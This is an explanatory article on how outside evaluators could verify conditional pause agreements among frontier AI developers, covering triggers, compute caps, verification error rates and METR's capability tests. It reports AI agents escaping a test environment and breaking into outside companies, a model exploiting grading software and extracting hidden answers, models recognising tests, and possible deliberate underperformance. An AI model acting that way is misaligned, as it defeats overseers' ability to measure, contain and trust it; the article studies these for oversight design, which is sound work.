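# Independent evaluators as verifiers of conditional pauses in AI development

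## What a conditional pause is and why an outside verifier is proposed

A conditional pause agreement is a commitment by one or more developers of artificial intelligence (AI) to stop or limit specified work if a stated condition is met. The agreements under discussion concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI systems, which are built by a small number of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. These models can develop abilities that nobody planned, and some are dangerous, such as finding security flaws in software or helping to design a biological weapon. A conditional pause sets out in advance what the companies will do when that happens. There are no reports yet of an outside body verifying a pause under such an agreement, so much of the subject consists of proposals and practices that companies and their testers developed for other purposes.

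Suppose three companies agree that if any of their models can take over a corporate network without human help, all three will stop training models of that size or larger until outside testers find that the safeguards hold. The three companies are the parties. The trigger, meaning the condition that starts the pause, is the ability to take over the network. The restricted work is training at or above that size. The resumption condition, which somebody must show has been met before the work restarts, is the testers' finding. If any of these parts is loosely worded, a company can go on much as before and claim that it has kept its word. The verifier judges whether it has. An evaluator, an outside organisation that tests a developer's models or examines its practices, could fill this role.

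A moratorium has no trigger. The best-known call for one, the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, asked all laboratories to stop training the largest models for at least six months, whatever those models could do. Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities without necessarily halting anything. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, used the word in this sense in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) and specified that he did not mean an end to model training or technical progress. The difference matters to a verifier because a single forbidden training run breaks a pause, while checking pacing requires saying how fast is too fast. Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argued on ChinaTalk's *ModelTalk* that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still preferred pacing to "pause".

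### From if-then commitments to a shared auditor

The conditional form goes back to 2023, when developers and safety researchers began to write "if-then commitments". In these, a company commits that if a model shows a given dangerous capability, it will have a given protection in place before it goes further. *Challenges in Creating "If-Then Commitments" for Extreme Security* (Painter, 2025) describes the company policies that grew out of this as sets of conditional red lines. Painter is policy director at METR, a research organisation that tests models for dangerous capabilities. Each commitment binds one company. Unless that company brings in somebody else, it also writes the condition, runs the test and decides whether its protections are good enough.

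Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, took the step from one company to several in September 2023. Both worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute, and they started from a gap. In a survey of 51 experts that they cite, 93 percent agreed that laboratories should pause development on finding sufficiently dangerous capabilities, but hardly anybody had worked out what the other laboratories should do in that case. Their scheme has five steps:

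1. Evaluators or the developers themselves test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. When a model fails, its developer pauses.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause related work too.
4. The developer contains the model, finds out why it failed and puts safeguards in place.
5. Work resumes only when the safeguards reach a set threshold.

During the pause in the second step, the developer stops training and fine-tuning the model, stops developing and deploying similar ones, restricts access to similar models already on the market and holds back related publications. Alaga and Schuett do not specify how dangerous a model must be to fail or what makes two models "similar". They suggest that the bar for restarting might be higher than the bar for stopping, and could, for example, require a harder and more varied set of tests.

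They then work out four versions, which differ mainly in who does the checking.

| Version | Who tests the models | Who checks that developers pause | Who decides on resumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Developers, a third party or both | Nobody, apart from public pressure and whistleblowers | Each developer for itself |
| Pausing agreement | An auditor | The other developers, with contractual penalties | The developers together |
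| Mutual auditor | One auditor for all | The auditor | The auditor |
| Required pausing | An auditor | A regulator | The regulator, on the auditor's advice |

The mutual auditor is the version closest to current proposals for verifiers. Every participating developer signs a contract with the same auditor, authorising it to test all the developer's frontier models and to tell the other developers if one fails. The developer promises to pause if one of its own models fails or if the auditor reports a failure at another developer, and to restart only with the auditor's permission. The rivals need not negotiate with one another directly. Alaga and Schuett think that using a third party might ease some of the problems with antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, though they leave the legal analysis to others.

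If a model at company A fails a test, company B must stop work too, and perhaps lose a great deal of revenue, even though B's own models have all passed and B never saw A's result. B will want to know that the test was fair, and A will want to know that B has really stopped and isn't using the time to catch up. A single auditor running the same tests against the same thresholds gives both companies something to rely on, and Alaga and Schuett expect outside tests to be less biased than a company's own. If each developer hires a separate auditor, the thresholds become hard to compare, and a company that is behind may even welcome a failed test as a way to hold back the leaders.

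Alaga and Schuett also see drawbacks to the arrangement. Companies may refuse to give one body so much discretion over their business. Some tests are themselves hazardous because the tester tries to elicit the behaviour people fear, and a pause may come too late if a model is already dangerous. They claim only that access to the models would let the auditor monitor compliance "at least to some extent". That qualification is important because an auditor with access to one model can find out what it can do, but learns little about a training run elsewhere on an undisclosed model.

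### Why a developer's own word is not enough

The plainest reason is money. Alaga and Schuett estimate that a developer that pauses could lose millions or even billions of dollars in revenue, along with its place in the market. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, applies this argument to Anthropic, which was preparing to sell shares to the public and telling investors of a potential $30 trillion market while its chief executive, Amodei, called for restraint. Karpf's argument doesn't depend on Amodei being insincere. Amodei himself had predicted, in a January 2026 essay that Glenn Lockwood excerpts on his website, that commercial competition would make it increasingly hard to focus on the risks of autonomous AI, and he named legislation as the only solution.

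The developer also holds nearly all the evidence. It knows which training runs are under way, which tests it ran and which results it left out. Anthropic's published reports on its models and their risks run to hundreds of pages, but *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models* (Ball, 2026) quotes Amodei's concession that "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Such reports can mislead without anyone lying. Alaga and Schuett similarly argue that a developer testing its own models can, intentionally or not, run the tests in a way that keeps the models just below the threshold.

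Even an honest company faces a further difficulty, because what it should do depends on what it believes about its rivals. Suppose companies A and B have promised each other to stop, but neither can see into the other's data centres. The scores below are invented, and a higher score means a better outcome for that company.

| | B stops | B carries on |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | A 3, B 3 | A 0, B 2 |
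| A carries on | A 2, B 0 | A 1, B 1 |

Both companies prefer a joint pause to any other outcome. Let *p* be A's estimate of the probability that B has really stopped. Stopping is then worth 3*p* to A on average, while carrying on is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or 1 + *p*, so stopping is better only if *p* is greater than one half. If A thinks *p* is 40 percent, it carries on. B reasons the same way, and each ends up with 1 instead of 3, although neither wanted to cheat. A verifier that both companies trust can fix this just by telling each company whether the other has really stopped.

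The more competitors a company has, the less confident it can be that all of them have paused. If it has seven competitors and is 90 percent confident that each has stopped, it should put the chance that all seven have stopped at about 48 percent, assuming they decide independently. That is too low if one company carrying on is enough to spoil the pause for the rest.

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a harsher game, in which each side does better by carrying on, whatever the other does. Raising the score for carrying on alone from 2 to 4 turns the game in the table into a prisoner's dilemma. Carrying on is now worth 1 + 3*p*, which is more than the 3*p* from pausing at every value of *p*, so A does better by carrying on however likely B is to pause. A verifier can still help, but only by making cheating worth less than keeping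 the promise. If it catches a breach with probability *d*, early enough for the other company to resume before the cheat has gained anything, both companies then score 1. Cheating is therefore worth 4 − 3*d*, against 3 for keeping the promise, so keeping the promise is better once *d* exceeds one third.

False alarms raise that threshold because they can end a pause that everyone was keeping. If the verifier wrongly accuses an honest company one time in ten, and the pause collapses each time, then *d* has to exceed 0.4.

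Which game the companies are playing is disputed. *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, an opinion piece in The New Indian Express, summarises a model by researchers at KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In the model, two racers differ in capability, the winner gains an advantage, and the harm from losing control of the technology may outweigh the value of winning. In one scenario, both sides would rather pause but each fears that the other will exploit its pause, which is roughly the situation in the table above. In another, the leader pauses and the laggard sprints. Verification helps much less there, since it would only confirm that the laggard is sprinting. According to the model, that situation ends when the laggard comes to fear a catastrophe more.

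### How the commitments moved in 2026

Anthropic made the best-known promise to pause in its Responsible Scaling Policy, which ties the company's safeguards to the capabilities of its models. It pledged to pause if the safeguards were inadequate, but Version 3.0 of the policy, in force from 24 February 2026, dropped that pledge. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, in the newsletter thezvi, reproduces a list of complaints by Nathan Calvin, a critic of the company, who says the new version abandons "unilateral commitments to slow or stop" where Anthropic cannot give enough assurance about risk. Semafor reported at the time, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The change is easy to understand from the payoff table, where stopping alone scores 0.

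Anthropic still saw value in a joint pause. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic calls for global slowdown in advanced AI development* (2026) reports that in June the company said the world would benefit from being able to slow or temporarily halt frontier development. On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents (AI systems that act on a computer by themselves) had escaped a test environment and broken into at least two outside companies, including Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. Axios reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said afterwards that the industry might have to pace development so that society could strengthen its defences.

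An open letter titled "Pacing the Frontier" followed a week later. Nolan (2026) reported on it for Fortune the next day in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, and by 2 August the programmer Simon Willison (2026) put the number of signatures at 1,324. Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, both signed. The signatories asked the US government to support international work on the technical and political tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI development. As thezvi points out in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, they wanted mechanisms that would make coordination possible later, not a slowdown now. Their request suggests that such mechanisms did not yet exist, since the signatories were the people best placed to know.

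Amodei's essay followed on 12 September. He gave two reasons for the change of heart: AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and the Hugging Face break-in had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents (agents pursuing aims their developers did not intend) might do. He set out three steps, which need not come strictly in this order. First, each frontier company gives a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its employees. Second, companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. They would need government help to do this because competition law stands in the way. The third step is coordination with authoritarian governments, as far as possible.

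Much of the later debate relies on Amodei's description of the evaluators. He writes that their role is to "verify adherence to safety practices and commitments", report incidents, and help judge how well aligned the models are by examining the training pipelines and processes as well as the finished product. He calls this the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable, and compares it with the supervisors whom banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. In a later passage quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he says the evaluators can check "at the level of nuts and bolts" whether a company follows the training, deployment, operational and safeguards practices it claims to follow.

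The evaluators would compare a company's conduct with its own claims. If Anthropic promised to pause under stated conditions, they could presumably check that promise too. But Amodei doesn't specify a trigger, restricted work or a resumption condition in this step. Alaga and Schuett propose an auditor as part of a contract that says when everyone must stop, whereas Amodei would bring in evaluators first and seek an agreement on limits afterwards. His order is reasonable because companies that can't check on each other have little reason to sign anything, and he expects voluntary standards to go better once permanent evaluators are in place. However, a company could complete the first step without having promised to pause.

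Anthropic immediately committed to that step, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. Musk, who leads xAI, wrote only "Dario is right", which Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* sensibly does not count as an endorsement of the whole plan. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development both infeasible and undesirable.

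### Who might do the verifying

The developer is the cheapest and best-informed choice of verifier. Its staff know the systems, trade secrets stay within the company, and only the developer can do some of the work, such as containing a model that has failed a test. Whistleblower programmes could make its reports somewhat more believable. Developers could also check each other, as in the pausing agreement. In a survey that Alaga and Schuett cite, scrutiny between laboratories scored 0.7 on a scale from −2 to 2. It was among the least popular measures listed, though more experts agreed with it than disagreed.

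Private evaluators have the skills to act as verifiers and increasingly have access to developers. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), by the evaluator Apollo Research, proposes that outside teams try to verify or falsify a developer's specific safety claims and report publicly. It warns that this may achieve little if the teams lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on the developer's decisions. It argues that evaluators should work inside the company because tests on the final checkpoint (the saved version of a model shortly before release) come too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the behaviour behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development. Few such organisations exist, however. In 2023 Alaga and Schuett could name only one that seemed able to act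 as mutual auditor, ARC Evals, which has since become METR. Three years later, ChinaTalk still referred to METR's "monopoly on trust".

Unlike a private evaluator, a government institute could have the legal power to demand documents and to stop a company that refuses. Alaga and Schuett also argue on grounds of legitimacy that democratic institutions should have a part in the decision if the capabilities really threaten public safety. Amodei moved some way towards this in June. The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a cold war playbook* reports that he called for mandatory tests by qualified third parties, with a government agency able to block or withdraw models that pose unacceptable risks, much as aviation authorities do with aircraft. The obstacle in the United States is limited capacity. ChinaTalk's discussion put the resources of CAISI, the federal centre that tests AI models,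 at $10 million.

None of these would easily satisfy a rival in another country. A developer in China or the US has little reason to take the word of the other country's institute, and Amodei holds that US companies should not slow down alone while Chinese laboratories remain free to advance. This is the case for an international inspectorate with staff whom both governments accept. It is the least developed of the candidates, and arms control offers only partial guidance. According to The New Indian Express, the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 left out underground nuclear tests because other countries could not detect them from a distance. The later SALT agreements limited missiles, which satellites can count. A data centre training a new model looks the same from outside as one answering users' questions, so inspectors would have to go in. The Indian Express reports that a full global pause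 remains unlikely because compliance would be so hard to verify.

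## The five claims a verifier would have to check

An inspector who gets into a data centre still has to know what to look for, and the word "pacing" is little help. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, complains that no one knows what it means or how anybody would put it into operation. A conditional pause is easier to break down. To report that companies are keeping one, a verifier may have to establish five things:

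1. A model has reached the trigger, or no model has.
2. The restricted work has stopped.
3. The work still allowed has stayed within its limits.
4. The companies have left no relevant models, chips or research undeclared.
5. A company that wants to restart has met the resumption condition.

One of these claims can be true while another is false. For example, a company could halt a large training run on the agreed day and use the freed chips for research on the next run.

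### How pacing proposals differ

Not every proposal needs all five claims checked. Lifland (2026) wrote *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development and drafts policy for it. He sorts proposals by whether the slowdown depends on a condition, what safeguards they require, which inputs to AI research they restrict, and what someone must verify to enforce them. Safeguards are targeted measures that make development safer, such as keeping a model's reasoning in a form that people can read. The inputs include researchers' labour and, above all, computing power (compute).

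Lifland's example of an unconditional proposal is a cap of 10 percent on the compute that companies use for AI research, whatever their models can do. A verifier would have to check for compliance with the cap and for hidden compute, but not for a trigger. IFP, an American policy institute, made a conditional proposal in August 2026. The government would first specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to pose severe risks, and set thresholds for them. A company that crossed a threshold would have an incentive to move resources into safety research or into spreading existing AI. Lifland places "quasi-conditional" pacing between the two. Somebody adjusts the limits as events unfold, but without a written rule, so a verifier has no stated condition to check.

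Lifland's main argument is about proposals that seem to need only safeguards. Suppose companies must monitor all their AI agents. A company that hasn't installed the monitoring would have to pause some activity until it does, perhaps all training above a certain size, and somebody would have to confirm that none of its data centres is doing such training. Even a company that has installed the monitoring could switch it off on chips the auditors don't know about. Lifland concludes that nearly every proposal requires verified compute allocation disclosures (VCAD), which are regular reports of how a company uses its compute, checked by an outside auditor. He is promoting VCAD, and he puts his own confidence at medium. If a regime only fined companies for missing safeguards, nobody would have to verify a pause, but enforcing the fines would still depend on knowing about all the chips.

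### An invented agreement between two developers

Loose wording can make a commitment impossible to verify. In September 2026, President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed a one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence", which says they "believe" that each company "should" adopt four layers of controls and audits. A former official of CFIUS, the committee that vets foreign investment in the United States, examines this wording in Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*. Any government lawyer would strike both words from a CFIUS agreement, the official writes, because nothing could prove such a sentence false. "Will" or "shall" would be better. The accord uses "will" only where the companies promise to meet regularly, so failing to meet is about the only breach anyone could prove.

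Suppose that two fictional developers, Alder and Birch, want to do better. The agreement below, also fictional, measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs.

| Part | First draft | Clause that a verifier can check |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | "The companies should act if a model becomes dangerously good at hacking." | Every eight weeks the verifier will test each model that either company has trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP, released or not. A model reaches the trigger if it takes over at least 10 of 100 simulated corporate networks without human help. The verifier will notify both companies within two days. |
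| Restricted work | "Work on more powerful models will stop." | From the seventh day after the notice, neither company will train a model beyond 10²⁶ FLOP in total, or add training to a model already above that, unless the verifier approves the training as part of a safeguard. |
| Work still allowed | "Both companies will slow development." | In each two-week period, each company will spend on capabilities research no more than 15 percent of the chip-hours it had in the two weeks before the notice. A disputed project counts as capabilities research until the verifier rules otherwise. |
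| Declarations | "Both companies will be open about their resources." | Every two weeks each company will list its models above 10²⁵ FLOP, every site where it owns or rents more than 1,000 AI chips, and any capabilities research that others do for it. |
| Resumption | "Work can restart when it is safe." | A company may restart when the verifier finds that its most capable model, with safeguards on, takes over none of 300 new networks, and that outside specialists with four weeks' access cannot get round the safeguards. Until then the restrictions stay. |

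The cap and the two-week period follow *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026). In its example, pacing reduces the share of compute a company uses for capabilities research from 66 to 20 percent and raises the share that serves customers from 19 to 51 percent. In the version on the AI Futures Project's blog, Larsen and Dean (2026) roughly estimate that a 15 percent cap starting in January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion (a runaway acceleration in which AI improves AI) by a year. They think that is most likely too little to prevent AI from taking over, and they are "not very confident in any given detail" of the plan.

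A 15 percent limit needs a stated period. If Alder normally spends 66 percent of its compute on capabilities research and the limit applied to the yearly average, it could continue at full speed for nearly twelve weeks and still comply, as long as it did none for the rest of the year. The limit also needs a fixed base. If Alder doubled its stock of chips during the pause, 15 percent of the new total would be 30 percent of the old one. The clause therefore sets the limit as a share of the chip-hours Alder had before the notice.

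Lifland proposes capping research as well as halting the large training runs, to avoid what he calls a software overhang. If researchers keep improving their methods during the pause, the improvements will pile up, and the first large run afterward could use them all at once. Other companies or governments might also steal them in the meantime.

### Which trigger to use

Alder and Birch have chosen a capability trigger, although an amount of computation would be much easier to check. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that training compute generally rises with a model's capabilities and potential risks. Developers can measure compute early, and outsiders can verify the figure. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) adds that only a few companies have enough computing power to matter, so there are fewer places to watch. The European Union's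 AI Act, cited in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025), already uses a compute threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" once its training exceeds 10²⁵ FLOP. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would restrict the scale of training directly through an agreement led by the United States and China.

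But training compute matters here only as a proxy for risk, and Heim and Koessler call it an imperfect one. It gets worse over time because better algorithms need less compute for the same result. If the compute needed for a given ability halved every year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP today would take about 1.25 × 10²⁵ in three years, an eighth of what would set off a trigger at 10²⁶. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* adds that what a model can do also depends on its tools, such as web search or a coding environment, which the training figure doesn't include.

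A capability trigger is tied more directly to the danger. Alder and Birch are worried about break-ins, so their verifier tests for break-ins. But an ability appears in a test only if someone brings it out, and a company might even train its models to do badly on the tests on purpose. According to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, testers could probably detect this, for instance by giving the model extra training on the task to see whether its score jumps. But in 2025 Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker, judged that capability evaluations were not on track to play the role people expected of them.

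The third possibility is to wait for an incident. In the Hugging Face break-in, according to Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements*, hundreds of the roughly 1,200 escaped agents attacked the company's infrastructure. The attack made their capabilities clear without a benchmark. About 95 percent of the agents were running an internal research model, so a trigger that covered only released products would have missed most of them. An incident trigger would have revealed the danger only after the attack. It also relies on companies to report events that outsiders never see. A company that monitors its agents well will find more near misses than a careless one, and so may have to pause more often.

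The easiest trigger to check is the furthest from the harm. People can count chips and measure electricity before a model exists, but how much damage the model might do depends on what happens afterwards, including the training methods, the tools, the safeguards and the people who use it. A trigger closer to the damage has to account for more of these, and each one adds more judgement or more delay. The AI Futures Project goes furthest in that direction. Its best guess at the ideal regime is a ceiling on risk itself, for example less than a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month, as estimated by outside assessors. It also concedes that nobody could prove an assessor's judgement biased.

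OpenAI has suggested a measure somewhere between compute and capability. thezvi reports in *AI #197* that it proposed tracking the perplexity of its base models, or how badly they predict text before the company trains them into products. Better methods as well as more chips can lower perplexity, but Birch can't tell from a low figure whether Alder's model can take over a network. The invented agreement instead uses compute to decide which models the verifier must test and capability to decide whether everyone pauses.

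### Where capabilities research ends

The cap on capabilities research is harder to define. Suppose Alder's researchers find a way to make a model notice its own mistakes. The safety team wants the method because fewer errors would slip through, and the product team wants it because the model would write better code. The AI Futures Project expects most research to mix safety and capabilities in this way, and expects regulators to struggle to classify it because the company knows far more about its projects than they do.

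Dean and Larsen define capabilities compute broadly, as compute that has *any* positive effect on capabilities, even if the same work also improves safety. The core activities are running experiments to improve algorithms and data, generating or filtering data, training more capable models, and using existing models inside the company to help with any of these. The definition also includes customer traffic that the company later trains on. Alder's mistake-noticing project counts as capabilities work. Safety research falls outside the cap only if its effect on capabilities is minimal.

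They admit that they have no crisp definition and that there are many edge cases. They think the exact position of the line matters little, provided that no company can use the compute on the other side of it to greatly improve capabilities. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, explain more fully what a definition has to do. Cutting the compute it covers should slow AI progress substantially, even when companies reshape or relabel their work to fall outside the definition, and reasonable experts should mostly agree on how to classify a given activity.

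Westover and Sheffield point out that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would pass all these tests. They reject that approach because they want companies to be able to spend the rest of their compute on safety, and because outside access to models spreads power and information. But in doubtful cases, they would rather count harmless work as capabilities research than let useful capabilities research through. They are content to ignore activities that use very little compute. Larsen commented on drafts of their piece, so its agreement with his proposal isn't independent support.

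The broad line could reduce safety research, even though the pause is meant to give that research time to catch up. If the mistake-noticing project needs 5 percent of Alder's compute, it uses up a third of the cap, and Alder may use the allowance for something more profitable instead.

The AI Futures Project's August proposal tries to avoid the sorting. Companies would have to spend a minimum share of their compute, perhaps 5 percent at first and 25 percent later, on safety research whose results and code they publish, with limited exceptions. A company that slipped capabilities work into this share would pay the full cost of work its competitors could then use. But companies might also keep their best production code out of the experiments for fear of leaks, which would make the safety research less relevant. Alder and Birch follow Dean and Larsen, whose approach keeps trade secrets inside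 the company but leaves the verifier with more disputes to settle.

### Evidence and mistakes

*Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) separates the question of which activities to verify from the question of how certain a verifier must be. Once the clauses are written, the required level of certainty still has to be settled, and it depends partly on who has the evidence.

| Claim | Who holds the facts | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
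|---|---|---|---|
| No model has reached the trigger | The developer; an evaluator with access to the models | Low scores after testers have tried hard to bring the ability out | A test in which a model takes over ten networks |
| The restricted work has stopped | The developer; cloud companies that rent it chips | Training records that end by the deadline, and chips moved to other tasks | A saved version of a banned model dated after the deadline |
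| Allowed work is within its limits | The developer's research staff, who know what each job was for | Compute records that match the code and project plans | A "safety" project whose results turn up in a more capable model |
| Nothing is undeclared | The developer; in part, chip sellers, power suppliers and former staff | Chip purchases, power use and declared sites that tally | One undeclared model or site |
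| The resumption condition is met | The developer, which built the safeguards; the verifier, which tests them | No takeover in 300 attempts, and specialists who fail to get through | One takeover with the safeguards on |

The developer appears in every row. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, gives an idea of what a company can know about itself: how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and where its compute goes. Anthropic chose those measures and published the first results itself, though it plans to have embedded evaluators monitor them.

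If a verifier wrongly decides that a model has reached the trigger, two companies stop for nothing. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, observes that rivals can gain on them every week they hold back. IFP adds that economic growth and new medicines could be delayed. The United States would also lose some of its lead over China, although ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts that lead at six to seven months and doubts that limits on companies' inputs would use it all up. Failing to detect that a model has reached the trigger is worse if the danger is real, because the pause never begins and both companies go on training.

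Testing on more networks makes both mistakes less likely. With 20 networks and a threshold of two successes, a model that succeeds 5 percent of the time would reach the trigger by luck in about 26 percent of evaluations, and one that succeeds 15 percent of the time would miss it in about 18 percent, if the attempts are independent. With 100 networks and a threshold of ten, those figures fall to about 3 and 6 percent. Adding networks doesn't help if the model performs below its ability on all of them.

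Once the pause has begun, a missed breach hurts the honest company first. If Birch has stopped and Alder hasn't, Birch goes on losing ground because the verifier has told it that Alder has stopped too. False accusations are also a problem. With two companies reporting every two weeks, the verifier makes 52 checks a year on the cap alone. If each has a 1 percent chance of wrongly showing a breach, the chance of at least one false alarm in the year is about 41 percent. The verifier would therefore be wise to ask the company about a first odd reading before reporting a breach. A reading of 16 percent against a cap of 15 may be a clerical error, but a new version of a banned model is hard to explain as a mistake.

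The verifier can't prove that nothing is undeclared, however long it searches, though a single discovery would disprove it. The other findings depend on this claim. If the verifier misses a data centre, its finding that Alder used 14 percent of its chip-hours on capabilities research covers only the chips it knew about. If it wrongly accuses Alder of hiding one, Alder may have to open confidential sites to disprove the accusation, and Birch may leave the agreement before Alder has done so.

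Restarting too early exposes the public to the danger that caused the pause, perhaps from a stronger model, and a late restart prolongs the pause unnecessarily. The bar is 300 networks because a model that takes over none of 100 could still have a true success rate as high as about 3 percent, at 95 percent confidence. With 300 failures, that upper limit falls to about 1 percent. These limits apply only to networks like the tested ones, and only if the model behaves the same way outside the test.

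The verifier may also be unable to decide. Rodriguez reports that researchers testing Astra, a powerful OpenAI model, found that about half the time it could tell it was in a test. They told OpenAI they couldn't say whether it was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Under Alder and Birch's resumption clause, the same answer would keep the restrictions in place.

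## Evidence from model tests that the trigger has been reached

Alder and Birch must pause when a model takes over at least 10 of 100 simulated corporate networks. To determine whether a model has reached that threshold, the verifier must choose tasks that represent the danger, obtain the right version of the model, get it to perform as well as it can, score its attempts, estimate the score's uncertainty, and compare the result with the threshold. A bad choice at any step can produce the wrong answer. No rival developers are publicly known to have paused because of such a test, but METR took most of these steps in June 2026, when it assessed whether OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was capable enough to pose a catastrophic risk.

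### METR's estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task that a model completes half the time. Length is how long a human expert would need for the task. A model with an 11-hour horizon may finish an 11-hour task in minutes, and it may still fail at some tasks that take a person ten minutes.

The tasks are mostly coding problems, which take people between a few minutes and a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its suite from 170 tasks to 228 and raised the number that take people eight hours or more from 14 to 31. The revision changed its estimate of GPT-5's time horizon by 55 percent, although the model was the same. Companies that tied a pause to a time horizon would have to agree on one version of the suite, since a later revision could start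 a pause or prevent one.

For the June test, OpenAI gave METR (2026) the final checkpoint of Sol and a "railfree" version, which doesn't refuse dangerous requests. METR could read the model's raw chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI also provided a guide to setting up its harness, the software through which a model runs commands and uses tools.

To turn successes and failures into a horizon, METR fits a logistic curve, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. In simplified form, the curve gives the chance *p* that the model completes a task that takes a person *t* hours:

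*p* = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)ᵏ)

The horizon is *h*, because *p* is one half when *t* equals *h*. The exponent *k* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer.

Sol's cheating made its results difficult to score. METR counts an attempt as cheating if the model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids, and it detected more cheating in Sol than in any public model it had tested with the same harness. On one task, Sol put exploits in its intermediate submissions to get information about the hidden tests used to grade it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that gave the expected answer.

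Suppose a model tries ten long tasks, completes four honestly, cheats on three and fails the other three. Its success rate is 40 percent if cheating counts as failure, 70 percent if it counts as success, and 57 percent if the testers exclude the tasks where it cheated. The gap between the estimates was far wider for Sol, partly because excluding the cheating left no data on several of the most informative long tasks. The table compares METR's three estimates with a hypothetical trigger of 16 hours, which is also about the point beyond which METR no longer trusts its current tasks.

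| How METR treats cheating | Estimate (95 percent interval) | Pause if the estimate is above 16 hours? | Pause if the upper bound is above 16 hours? |
|---|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours (5 to 40) | No pause | Pause |
| Leaves it out | 71 hours (13 to 11,400) | Pause | Pause |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Pause | Pause |

METR considers none of these numbers a robust measurement. Even under its standard method, the two rules lead to opposite decisions, and the choice between them depends on how bad a missed trigger is compared with a needless pause. A rule based on the estimate requires a pause when the horizon is more likely than not to be above 16 hours, which makes sense if the two mistakes are equally bad. A rule based on the upper bound requires a pause once there is a 2.5 percent chance that the horizon is above 16 hours, which makes sense only if missing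 the trigger is 39 times as bad. The interval of 5 to 40 hours suggests, very roughly, a 30 percent chance that Sol's horizon was above 16 hours. At those odds, a pause is worthwhile if a missed trigger is more than about 2.3 times as bad as a needless pause.

How to score cheating depends on what the trigger is for. If the concern is that a model can do long stretches of research, METR's standard method is sensible, since stealing the answer isn't research. But Alder and Birch are worried about models breaking into systems, and a model that breaks into the grading software has shown some skill at that. Alder and Birch's clause should specify what happens if a model attacks the scorer instead of the networks.

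METR judged Sol using other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend, not the time horizon. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art and could not fully automate AI research. A verifier could make the same kind of judgement, but a company could dispute it more easily than a count of networks, and some of the evidence for Sol came from OpenAI itself.

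In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) presented METR's latest evaluations of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* and concluded that the models' capabilities are also getting harder to measure.

### Why a model may score below its ability

A low score is reassuring only if the testers gave the model a fair chance to do well. A poor harness, unclear instructions or too small a computing budget can each hold it back. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* reports that a researcher at the company's 90th percentile used $23,000 worth of AI agents a day in October, at list prices. If the verifier spent as much on each of 100 networks, one evaluation would cost $2.3 million, and testing a single model every eight weeks would cost about $15 million a year. By ChinaTalk's figure, that is one and a half times the total funding of CAISI, the US government's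 testing centre. A network may well need less than a heavy user's daily spending, but a verifier on a small budget would test a weaker system than the one the developer uses.

Safeguards can hide an ability completely. If a model can attack a network but refuses to, the refusal looks like inability, and someone who later gets round the safeguards will find that the model can do it. Testing for the trigger therefore requires a version like the railfree Sol. The safeguards need to be on when evaluators test for resumption, since that test checks whether they hold.

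A model might also fail tests on purpose. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) describes how METR checked GPT-5 for this. An AI system reviewed GPT-5's written reasoning, which helped METR judge that deliberate underperformance was unlikely. The review also found many cases of cheating. OpenAI's answers to a checklist of questions about the model made METR more confident that the results weren't misleading.

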